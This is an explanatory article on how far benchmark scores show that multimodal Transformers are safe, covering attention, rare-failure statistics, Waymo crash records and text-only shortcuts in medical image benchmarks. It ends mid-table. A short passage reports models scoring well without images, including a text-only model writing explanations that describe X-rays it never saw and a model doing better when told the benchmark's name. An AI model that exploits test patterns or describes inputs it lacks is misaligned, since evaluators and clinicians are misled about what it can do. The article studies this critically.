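# Benchmark accuracy and the trustworthiness of multimodal Transformers in safety-critical use

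## Multimodal Transformers, benchmark scores and what certification means

A multimodal Transformer is a neural network built on attention that processes two or more kinds of input together, such as images and text, or camera pictures and lidar (distance measurements made with laser pulses). Researchers build these models to describe medical scans, locate cars and pedestrians around a vehicle, and turn written instructions into robot arm movements. Many of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Researchers usually report progress as benchmark accuracy, which is the share of items in a fixed test set that a model gets right or, for robots, the share of test tasks completed. How far a high score justifies relying on a model in safety-critical use depends on what the score measures and what someone wants to conclude from it.

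### Tokens and attention

A Transformer processes tokens, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent small pieces of the input. In text, each piece is a word or part of a word. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common method for images. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each patch into a row of numbers and multiplies that row by a learned matrix. With patches of that size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. The encoder also adds a vector to each token to record its position.

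Attention is the operation through which tokens exchange information. From each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, the network turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the output for the token is the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

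Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d$ is the dimension of each key. In self-attention, all three come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one input, such as the text, and the keys and values come from another, such as the image.

This formula does not depend on the kind of data. *Multimodal Learning With Transformers* (Xu, Zhu and Clifton, 2023) describes the tokens as nodes of a fully connected graph, so an image patch and a word can be neighbours. An unmodified Transformer can therefore take different kinds of input joined end to end. This generality has a drawback for safety work, because training alone determines how much weight each input gets and nothing in the architecture forces the model to use the image.

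### How designs combine their inputs

ViLBERT, an early vision-language design, has two streams of layers, one for words and one for image regions that an object detector picks out. At certain layers the streams swap keys and values, so that a word's query scores the image regions and a region's query scores the words. Lu, Batra and colleagues (2019) argued in *ViLBERT* that the two inputs need different amounts of processing because the region features are already the output of a deep network. In their experiments, the two-stream design beat a single shared stream.

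CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, joins the inputs much later. One encoder turns a picture into a vector and another does the same for a caption. Training, called contrastive alignment, moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the user writes one caption per class and takes the class whose caption vector is closest to the picture's. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flamingo* that such a model yields only a similarity score, so it can choose from a supplied list but cannot write an answer. This method also selects a class when no caption fits, because one caption is always closest.

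DeepMind's Flamingo is a vision-language model (VLM), which now usually means a multimodal Transformer that takes images and text and answers in text. A contrastively pretrained vision encoder produces image features, and a second module condenses them into 64 visual tokens. New cross-attention layers, inserted between the layers of a pretrained language model, let the text draw on those tokens. The language model's own weights stay frozen. The output of each new layer passes through a gate that starts at zero, so the model's initial output is exactly that of the text-only model, and images affect it only through training.

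Driving also poses a geometric problem, because each camera covers only part of the surroundings. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lays a bird's-eye-view grid over the ground around the car and gives each cell a learned query. The network places points at several heights above each cell, projects them into the camera images, and gathers features around the projected points. Each query also uses the grid from the previous moment, shifted to account for the car's motion, which helps the model estimate speed and find partly hidden objects. The model then predicts three-dimensional boxes around objects from the grid. BEVFormer takes only camera images as input, but it is relevant here because any driving Transformer with several sensors also has to merge views taken from different places.

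A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to output control commands. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) discusses GR00T N1, a robot model with two parts. A VLM converts a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the industrial object" into tokens and a high-level plan. A second Transformer uses those tokens to generate motor commands, such as joint positions and velocities, at high frequency. DriveTransformer applies a related approach to cars, replacing the usual chain of perception, prediction and planning with a single network. The drawback, Mondal and Jagtap note, is that if the car swerves, engineers have no separate detection output to inspect.

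### Where the models are in use

The clearest figures come from hospitals. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), VLMs for medical imaging have spread from radiology into pathology, dermatology, ophthalmology and cardiology. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that contain AI, 1,039 of them in radiology. That count covers every type of machine learning, and the share that uses multimodal Transformers is not stated. Hospitals also may not adopt an authorised device, since they still have to justify the cost and fit the tool into their work. The clinical AI that spread most widely in 2025 drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients and does not read scans.

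It is less clear how widely Transformers are used in vehicles and robots. Mondal and Jagtap report that they are widely used in both fields because attention can merge lidar, camera and joint-position signals and relate events far apart in time. However, the systems they review are published research designs: BEVFormer, DriveTransformer, GR00T N1, and V2X-ViT, which pools observations from several vehicles and roadside units. Mondal and Jagtap give no count of machines in service.

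### What accuracy measures

Suppose a test set holds $n$ items, each an input $x_i$ with a correct answer $y_i$, drawn from some distribution $D$ of possible items. For a model $f$, benchmark accuracy is

$$\hat{A}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is an estimate of $A_D$, the probability that $f$ is right on a fresh item from $D$.

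A benchmark's designers choose what counts as correct. In VQA 2.0, the question set on which Lu and colleagues tested ViLBERT, each question comes with ten human answers, and the score depends on how many of them match the model's answer. ViLBERT chooses from a fixed list of 3,129 answers. Driving benchmarks often combine several measures into one score. The main score on nuScenes, a public set of driving scenes, combines how many objects a model detects with how accurately it estimates their position, size and speed.

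People use benchmark scores in three ways. The first is to rank models. BEVFormer scored 56.9% on the nuScenes test set, while DETR3D, the best earlier camera-based method, scored 47.9%. Both were tested on the same scenes under the same rules, so the comparison is fair evidence that BEVFormer detects objects better in scenes of that kind. Whether 56.9% is good enough for any practical use doesn't matter for ranking. The second is to support a limited claim, such as that a model labels about 94 in 100 chest X-rays correctly at three named hospitals. For such a claim, the score itself matters, and so does an honest account of where the X-rays came from.

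Certification is a decision by a regulator or another accountable body to permit the use of a system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. It requires far more than a good benchmark score, but it does not prove that the system is beneficial. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and need not run a new clinical trial. A device can therefore score well and be cleared without anyone having measured whether patients do better with it. Stanford HAI cites an analysis of the 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024, which found that only 2.4% of the devices with clinical studies had data from a randomised trial.

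### Four steps from a score to a safety claim

An argument from $\hat{A}$ to the claim that a system is acceptably safe has to go from the sample to the test distribution, from the test distribution to real use, from average error to harmful error, and from the model to the whole system. Each step needs its own evidence.

**From sample to distribution.** $\hat{A}$ is a fair estimate of $A_D$ if the items are independent draws from $D$ and nobody tuned the model on them. Both conditions are easily violated. Alayrac and colleagues used five of their sixteen benchmarks to make design decisions, warned that the scores on those five might be biased, and held out the other eleven for a cleaner estimate. Independence is a problem in nuScenes, which Li and colleagues describe as 1,000 scenes of roughly 20 seconds, with labels twice a second. That is about five and a half hours of driving, including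 the test set, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same street. The dataset therefore contains far fewer separate situations than labelled frames, and a failure that occurs once in thousands of hours will probably not appear in it.

**From the test distribution to real use.** The claim depends on $A_U$, the accuracy over the situations $U$ met in actual operation, but the test estimates $A_D$, the accuracy on the test distribution $D$. Stanford HAI reports that a Microsoft diagnostic system built on a language model reached 85.5% on hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 20% for practising physicians. The physicians worked without their usual tools, and the journal chose the cases for their difficulty and edited them for print, so they differ from the cases a clinic ordinarily sees. With several kinds of input, $D$ and $U$ can differ in more ways.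 *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes within one kind of input from mismatches across inputs, such as when an input present in training is missing in use. Examples would be a lidar unit that fails on the road or a scan that arrives without the clinical notes.

**From average error to harmful error.** Accuracy charges the same price for every mistake. A safety claim concerns something closer to

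$$R_U=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim U}\left[c(f(x),y,x)\right]$$

where $c$ is the harm that follows from answering $f(x)$ in situation $x$ when the truth is $y$. Take two models that each misread 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays. If one raises 50 false alarms and the other misses 50 collapsed lungs, their accuracy is identical and their $R_U$ is not. The situation matters as well as the type of error, which is why $x$ appears in the cost: a detection score generally docks the same amount for a missed pedestrian on the pavement behind the car as for one in the lane ahead.

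**From model to system.** A model causes injuries as part of a whole system, whose brakes, screens, operators and procedures can reduce the effects of its errors or let them through. Mondal and Jagtap describe how GR00T N1 could let one through. If its VLM mistook a human hand for an industrial object, the motor component would carry out the resulting motion, because there is no check between the two. In medicine, the NOTIFY trials, which Stanford HAI lists among recent prospective studies, measured effects at the system level. They tested whether flagging early signs of heart disease that AI had spotted on routine CT scans led doctors to prescribe more cholesterol medication. If doctors ignored accurate flags, the model would still score well on accuracy but would not change treatment. A safety case is the document that assembles such evidence into one argument.

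A better score is direct evidence only about performance on $D$. An improvement from 95% to 99% does not establish that the test resembles real driving conditions, or that the errors in the remaining 1% of cases are mild. Accuracy may still correlate with other important properties, but each correlation needs its own evidence.

### The claim that capability is not enough

Mondal and Jagtap, two aerospace engineers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, concluded in February 2026 that even the most capable multimodal Transformers "cannot be deemed fully trustworthy for safety-critical deployment" without interpretability (some way of tracing how a model reached its output), uncertainty quantification (an estimate of how likely the output is to be wrong) or robustness to deliberately altered inputs. Trustworthiness here means the properties that justify relying on a model in a stated use, namely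 dependable performance, usable uncertainty estimates, robustness and inspectable decisions.

They base this view on omissions they find across published designs. Flamingo and CLIP, they write, provide no measure of epistemic uncertainty and can misclassify with high confidence. BLIP-2 is a vision-language model built around a frozen vision encoder, and its later stages cannot correct that encoder's weaknesses.

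Because this is a literature review and not an experiment, it can show that designers left certain mechanisms out, but not how often the resulting systems fail or whether adding the mechanisms would make them fail less. ViLBERT, CLIP and Flamingo date from 2019 to 2022, so "even the most capable" covers more than the models under discussion. Some of the criticism is also hasty. Mondal and Jagtap fault BEVFormer for giving a planner no confidence information, but a detector of this type does attach a score to each box, since the standard precision measure ranks boxes by that score. The fair criticism is that nobody has shown that the scores match how often errors actually occur.

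In the review, Mondal and Jagtap also suggest that trustworthiness may come from pairing imperfect networks with tools that verify their output, such as physics simulators or formal logic checkers, rather than from the network alone. They base this on AlphaGeometry, a system for proving theorems in which a Transformer proposes constructions and a symbolic engine derives their logical consequences. A bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. Geometry has complete rules for a checker to apply, but a street or a hospital ward does not, so using a checker there would also require evidence that the checker works.

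## What a test score can prove about rare failures

A test set is a sample, so a model's score on it gives only an estimate of the model's true error rate. How much the score proves depends mainly on how many independent items the test contains, and showing that a failure is rare takes a very large number of them.

### A test with no errors

Suppose a model answers all $n$ items correctly. Its true error rate $p$ may still be above zero, since a model that errs once in 10,000 items will usually get through a test of 1,000 without a mistake. If the items are independent, the probability of a flawless run is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a flawless run would happen only 5% of the time:

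$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a model that makes no errors on 1,000 test items could still have an error rate of about 0.3%, or one in 333. Lowering this upper bound to one in a million requires three million items without an error. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show it.

The calculation also assumes the developer ran the test once. If a developer tries twenty versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 0.3%, about one will get a perfect score by luck. If the developer publishes only that score, the bound no longer holds.

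### A test with some errors

A score of 98% on 1,000 items means 20 errors. The standard error of the error rate is $\sqrt{0.02\times0.98/1000}$, or about 0.44 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 1.1% to 2.9%. The exact binomial calculation gives 1.2% to 3.1%. The upper end of that interval is about two and a half times the lower end, and the model's true error rate may be near either.

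Small error rates matter more when a system makes many decisions. A car that reads its camera ten times a second processes 36,000 frames an hour. At a 1% error rate, it misreads 360 of them, or one every ten seconds on average.

How dangerous this is depends on how the errors are spread. If they are independent, software that tracks objects from frame to frame can ignore most of them, since three misses in a row would occur only about once in 28 hours. But the same 360 errors, with the same 99% frame accuracy, could come in twelve runs of 30 frames. The car would fail to detect an object for three seconds, twelve times an hour, and at 30 miles an hour it would travel about 40 metres each time.

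### Why frames and scans are not independent

Runs of errors are the more realistic case, because the cause of an error usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. A pedestrian half hidden by a van will still be half hidden in the next frame. Survey statisticians allow for this kind of clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. Each driving scene in nuScenes has roughly 40 labelled frames. If a test uses 1,000 frames from 25 such scenes and $\rho$ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the effective sample size is about 49, and the bound after an error-free test rises from 0.3% to about 6%. We also can't estimate $\rho$ from an error-free test, because there are no errors to correlate.

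Scans from one hospital have a similar problem. They share a scanner, an imaging protocol and a local population of patients. A thousand correct readings may support a narrow claim about that hospital, but they are a sample of one for estimating the share of hospitals where the model fails badly. Even if the hospital was chosen at random, the exact formula with $n=1$ gives an upper bound of 95% on that share. More scans from the same hospital don't lower this bound. Performance under distribution shift, where the data met in use differ from the test data, has to be measured separately.

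### Equal averages with different harm

The interval around an accuracy score counts all errors equally. Consider two pedestrian detectors, each tested on 10,000 pedestrians, 9,000 by day and 1,000 at night. Suppose a miss at night causes five times as much harm on average as a miss by day, because other safeguards also work less well in the dark. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

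| | Missed by day | Missed at night | Share detected | Weighted harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector A | 90 | 10 | 99% | 140 |
| Detector B | 18 | 82 | 99% | 428 |

Detector B does three times as much harm at the same average. Reporting results for each subgroup would reveal this but would also divide the test into smaller samples. If only 20 of the pedestrians in a test use wheelchairs and the model detects all of them, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be about 14%.

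Differences in severity also make the statistical problem harder. Suppose the worst kind of error does 1,000 times as much harm as a minor one. A flawless test of 1,000 items is still compatible with the worst error occurring 0.3% of the time, which would do three times as much expected harm as a minor error on every item. A test that tightly bounds accuracy can therefore place almost no bound on harm. The weights given to different errors are also a value judgement, so whoever makes the safety claim should state and defend them.

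### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before multimodal Transformers existed. The requirement most often quoted for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, so they don't consider the requirement excessive.

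Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing such a target needs. They treat the program as a black box that receives $K$ inputs per unit of time and fails on each with probability $p$. The probability of at least one failure by time $t$ is

$$P_{\text{sys}}(t)=1-(1-p)^{Kt}\approx1-e^{-Ktp}$$

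If the target is a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight and the system reads ten inputs a second, the failure probability per input, $p$, must be about $2.8\times10^{-15}$. The mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. One test unit would run for more than a million years on average before failing once, and 10,000 units running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure. The calculation doesn't depend on how the software works, so it applies equally to a neural network.

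Developers also fix the faults they find in testing, and reliability growth models estimate how much this improves the software. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to a program from an earlier experiment. It predicted that the program would reach the target after developers removed 23 bugs, but that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain are harder to find and matter less individually. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time. This problem is probably worse for a neural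 network, because retraining it on one kind of failure can change its behaviour on unrelated inputs.

Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, made the equivalent calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, the car would have to drive without a single death for

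$$\frac{-\ln0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx275\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer, because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. That estimate requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites the paper to argue for finding measures other than side-by-side comparisons.

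A system may well be reliable enough, but these results mean its developers can't prove that by testing before they put it into use.

### Ways to need fewer tests

One response is to count evidence from before the test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the observation that a claim such as "this system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand" always carries some doubt, and that more evidence rarely removes it. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that developed from this line of work, asks an assessor for only a partial statement of belief, for example that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$. The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits the statement. After $n$ successes and no failures, confidence that the rate is at most some larger value $b$ is at least

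$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

An assessor who is already 90% confident that the error rate is at most one in 10,000 needs about 830 correct answers in a row, with no errors, to be 95% confident that it is at most one in 1,000. The rule of three requires 3,000. If the initial confidence is only 50%, the number rises to about 3,270. The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior belief, which needs support from outside the test. For conventional software, that support might come from a simple design or a long record with similar products. It is harder to see what would justify 90% confidence in a large network that nobody can inspect in detail.

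Testing faster than real time helps some systems more than others. In Butler and Finelli's model, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, needs 1.32 years. A model that reads medical scans resembles the slow system much more than a car does. However, Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also decide whether each output is correct. For medical scans, the limit would probably be the supply of independent cases with reliable diagnoses rather than computing time.

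Simulation can also concentrate testing on dangerous situations. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about known dangers if the simulated vehicles and sensor signals behave like real ones, but it doesn't cover mistakes that only an automated car would make.

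Another approach is to count surrogate events, such as near-misses or minor injuries, which happen far more often than deaths. This requires a stable ratio between the surrogate and the serious outcome, and a ratio learned from human drivers may not apply to automated cars. In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. With such a different mix of crashes, the number of deaths per minor injury could be higher or lower than it is for human drivers.

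The infeasibility results also don't apply to every reliability target. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably impractical in many others. Driving is a better candidate for quantification than flying, because human drivers crash much more often than airliners fail. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about four per million hours, thousands of times the rate in the aviation target. A large fleet can collect enough data to test whether its crash rate differs from the human benchmark.

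### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts its crashes using reports that US regulators require, and calculates the human benchmark from police records and mileage data for the same areas. It excludes freeways from the benchmark and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported to the police. The results, in crashes per million miles, are as follows.

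| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The difference is too large to be chance. The published figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where about 58 were expected. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, and even the top of that range is 85% below the benchmark. Removing the correction for unreported injuries still leaves a reduction of about 74%, so the correction doesn't explain the result.

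Results for single cities are weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but over only 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate is 0.35 per million miles, above the city's human benchmark of 0.22.

An independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read Waymo's crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo, and their method doesn't require an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. They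 relied on Waymo for its mileage because no federal rule requires companies to publish it.

The average again doesn't show how uncertain the results are for subgroups. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Those data don't establish whether Waymo was much safer for cyclists or much more dangerous. Waymo's larger dataset now includes nine injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected. The two studies count different outcomes, but the newer figures are good evidence of a reduction in injuries.

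Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a deployment "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it is a lower standard than a careful driver would set. About half of the Waymo cars in their crash sample were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This explains part of the reduction in injuries but not the drop in airbag deployments, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

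The record on deaths is still inconclusive. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. The article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit him. If that were the only death and it counted against the system regardless of fault, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. The national death rate includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies automated vehicle safety, puts the distance needed at a billion miles.

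This evidence is much closer to a safety claim than a benchmark score is, because it measures harm in actual use. It covers a whole system, including the sensors, the brakes, the maps and the staff who advise the cars remotely. The results apply to that system within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. They don't provide an error rate for the neural networks inside it, and they can't support using a similar network in another vehicle or in a city with heavy snow.

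Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly passed the extended stop arms of school buses while children were getting off. In the same article, Koopman warns that a large software change may bring new problems. The 271.3 million miles combine many software releases because each release alone would have too little data. A new release has no miles of its own, so Waymo uses separate tests and a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough to deploy.

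## Correct answers that do not depend on the image

A large test set makes a score precise but doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Image questions usually come with text: the question itself, a list of options and often a short case history. If that text is enough to identify the right option, a correct answer is no evidence that the model can interpret a scan or a street scene. Researchers call this a shortcut, a pattern that lets a model answer test questions correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure.

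A model that uses case notes as a shortcut will diagnose most patients correctly, because the notes usually point towards the true diagnosis. The shortcut becomes dangerous when a scan contradicts the notes, because the model will then be wrong about the patients who most need their scans examined.

### How the text gives the answer away

Some answers are more common than others. If 70% of the yes-or-no questions in a test have the answer "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 70% on them. A case history also shows which answers are likely for a particular patient. A heavy smoker who coughs up blood may well have lung cancer, and a doctor would reasonably suspect it from the history alone, before seeing the scan.

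The wrong options in a multiple-choice question, called distractors, can also be too easy to rule out. To test this, researchers took 175 image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that they judged impossible to answer without the picture, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5 as text only. GPT-5 chose the right answer from five options 37.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then replaced some or all of the distractors with other conditions. GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell to 33.1% with one distractor replaced, 29.2% with two, 24.3% with three and 20.0% with all four. Its entire advantage over guessing therefore seems to have come from the original set of options.

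Leaked questions are another source of correct answers. Developers train large models on material from the web, where many exam questions appear with their answers. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* covers 298 radiology questions from past exams and educational sites, and spot checks found some of them online almost word for word. The study didn't repeat the test without images, so it is unknown how much of each score depended on them.

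The shortcuts that are hardest to notice are habits of the people, or the language models, that write the questions, such as making the right option slightly longer. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) showed how much such patterns can raise a score. The study used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The researchers trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters, which can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the benchmark's public training set. On a held-out test set, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

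This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of X-ray reading, because a model that can't process images came first. It is much weaker evidence about the other models in the comparison. The small model had been trained on 100,000 questions in the same style as the test, and the radiologists had no such practice. The result proves that the patterns exist and that a model can learn them, but a model without that training may not have learned them. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, tested without images, scored higher on two other medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which is a milder sign that general models do pick up such patterns.

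### Taking the images away

The most direct check is to repeat a test without its images. The researchers who selected the 175 questions also did this with 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, text only |
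|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

The JAMA questions hardly test vision. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than four percentage points when the images were removed, and clinicians who rated the benchmarks also judged most JAMA questions answerable from the text. On the 175 questions, GPT-5 scored about 29 points higher with the image than without it, so its 66.3% there is a better measure of how well it reads medical images than its 86.6% on JAMA.

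The models' ranking changes less than their scores. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 lead on all three sets, followed by o4-mini and then GPT-4o. The ordinary NEJM score would have been a reasonable guide to which of these models do better on questions that need the picture.

GPT-4o's 3.4% is far below what guessing would give because the model often declined to answer and reported that it couldn't see an image. In a hospital, this is the right response to a missing scan, but scoring only correct answers counts it as a failure. The other models almost always chose a diagnosis. When the researchers replaced one distractor with "unknown", GPT-5's text-only accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, apparently because it ruled out "unknown" and guessed among the other four options.

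Some of the smaller effects may be noise. Shuffling the answer options cut GPT-5's text-only score on the 175 questions from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model relied on the position of the answer. The same shuffle raised its score with images by eight questions, although the order of the options should not affect that score either.

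### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four models: GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used six benchmarks, three of them medical and three general, and two of the general ones consist of questions about videos. They define the mirage score as

$$M=\frac{A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{with}}}$$

where $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are a model's accuracy without and with the images. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when they had no images. Averaged over the models, the figure for single benchmarks ran from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

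These percentages are easy to misread, because the ratio gives credit for guessing. Consider VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, which consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Suppose a model gets 75% right with the images and flips a coin without them. Its mirage score is 50/75, or 67%, even though the text has told it nothing. If $g$ is the accuracy that guessing would give, a fairer ratio is

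$$M_c=\frac{A_{\text{without}}-g}{A_{\text{with}}-g}$$

With this correction, the coin-flipping model gets zero. GPT-5's ratio on the 175 NEJM questions falls from 0.57 to 0.38. Medical benchmarks look worse perhaps partly because one of them has only two possible answers.

Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, which is enough to calculate both ratios. MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM covers general medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects. The first two have five options per question and the third has four.

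| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | $M$ | $M_c$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
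| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

After the correction, the text alone still accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the models' improvement over guessing. That is a serious flaw in benchmarks used to measure vision, but the share is less than 70–80%.

The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run, which would explain the mismatch, but on these figures the claim is false for two of the nine pairings.

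Asadi and colleagues warn that better language skills may increasingly hide poor vision. The table offers some evidence against this. Gemini-3-Pro had the highest accuracy with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them, so it also gained the most from the images. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence, and Gemini-3-Pro might have scored lower without images partly because it declined to answer more often.

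The prompts named the benchmark and told the models to answer from the image provided. For most of the benchmarks, they also required the models to choose exactly one option. An answer given under these instructions doesn't prove that a model failed to notice the missing image.

### Whether the models use an image when they have one

A model that can answer correctly without the image may still use the image when it is available. A doctor who guesses correctly from the notes will usually look at the scan as well, and it may change her mind. Comparing accuracy with and without the image can't establish whether the model uses it, because the two figures don't show which questions the model got right each time.

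*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams for several medical professions, comes with a more informative comparison. It sorts questions into four groups according to whether the model is right with the image and right without it:

| | Right without image | Wrong without image |
|---|---|---|
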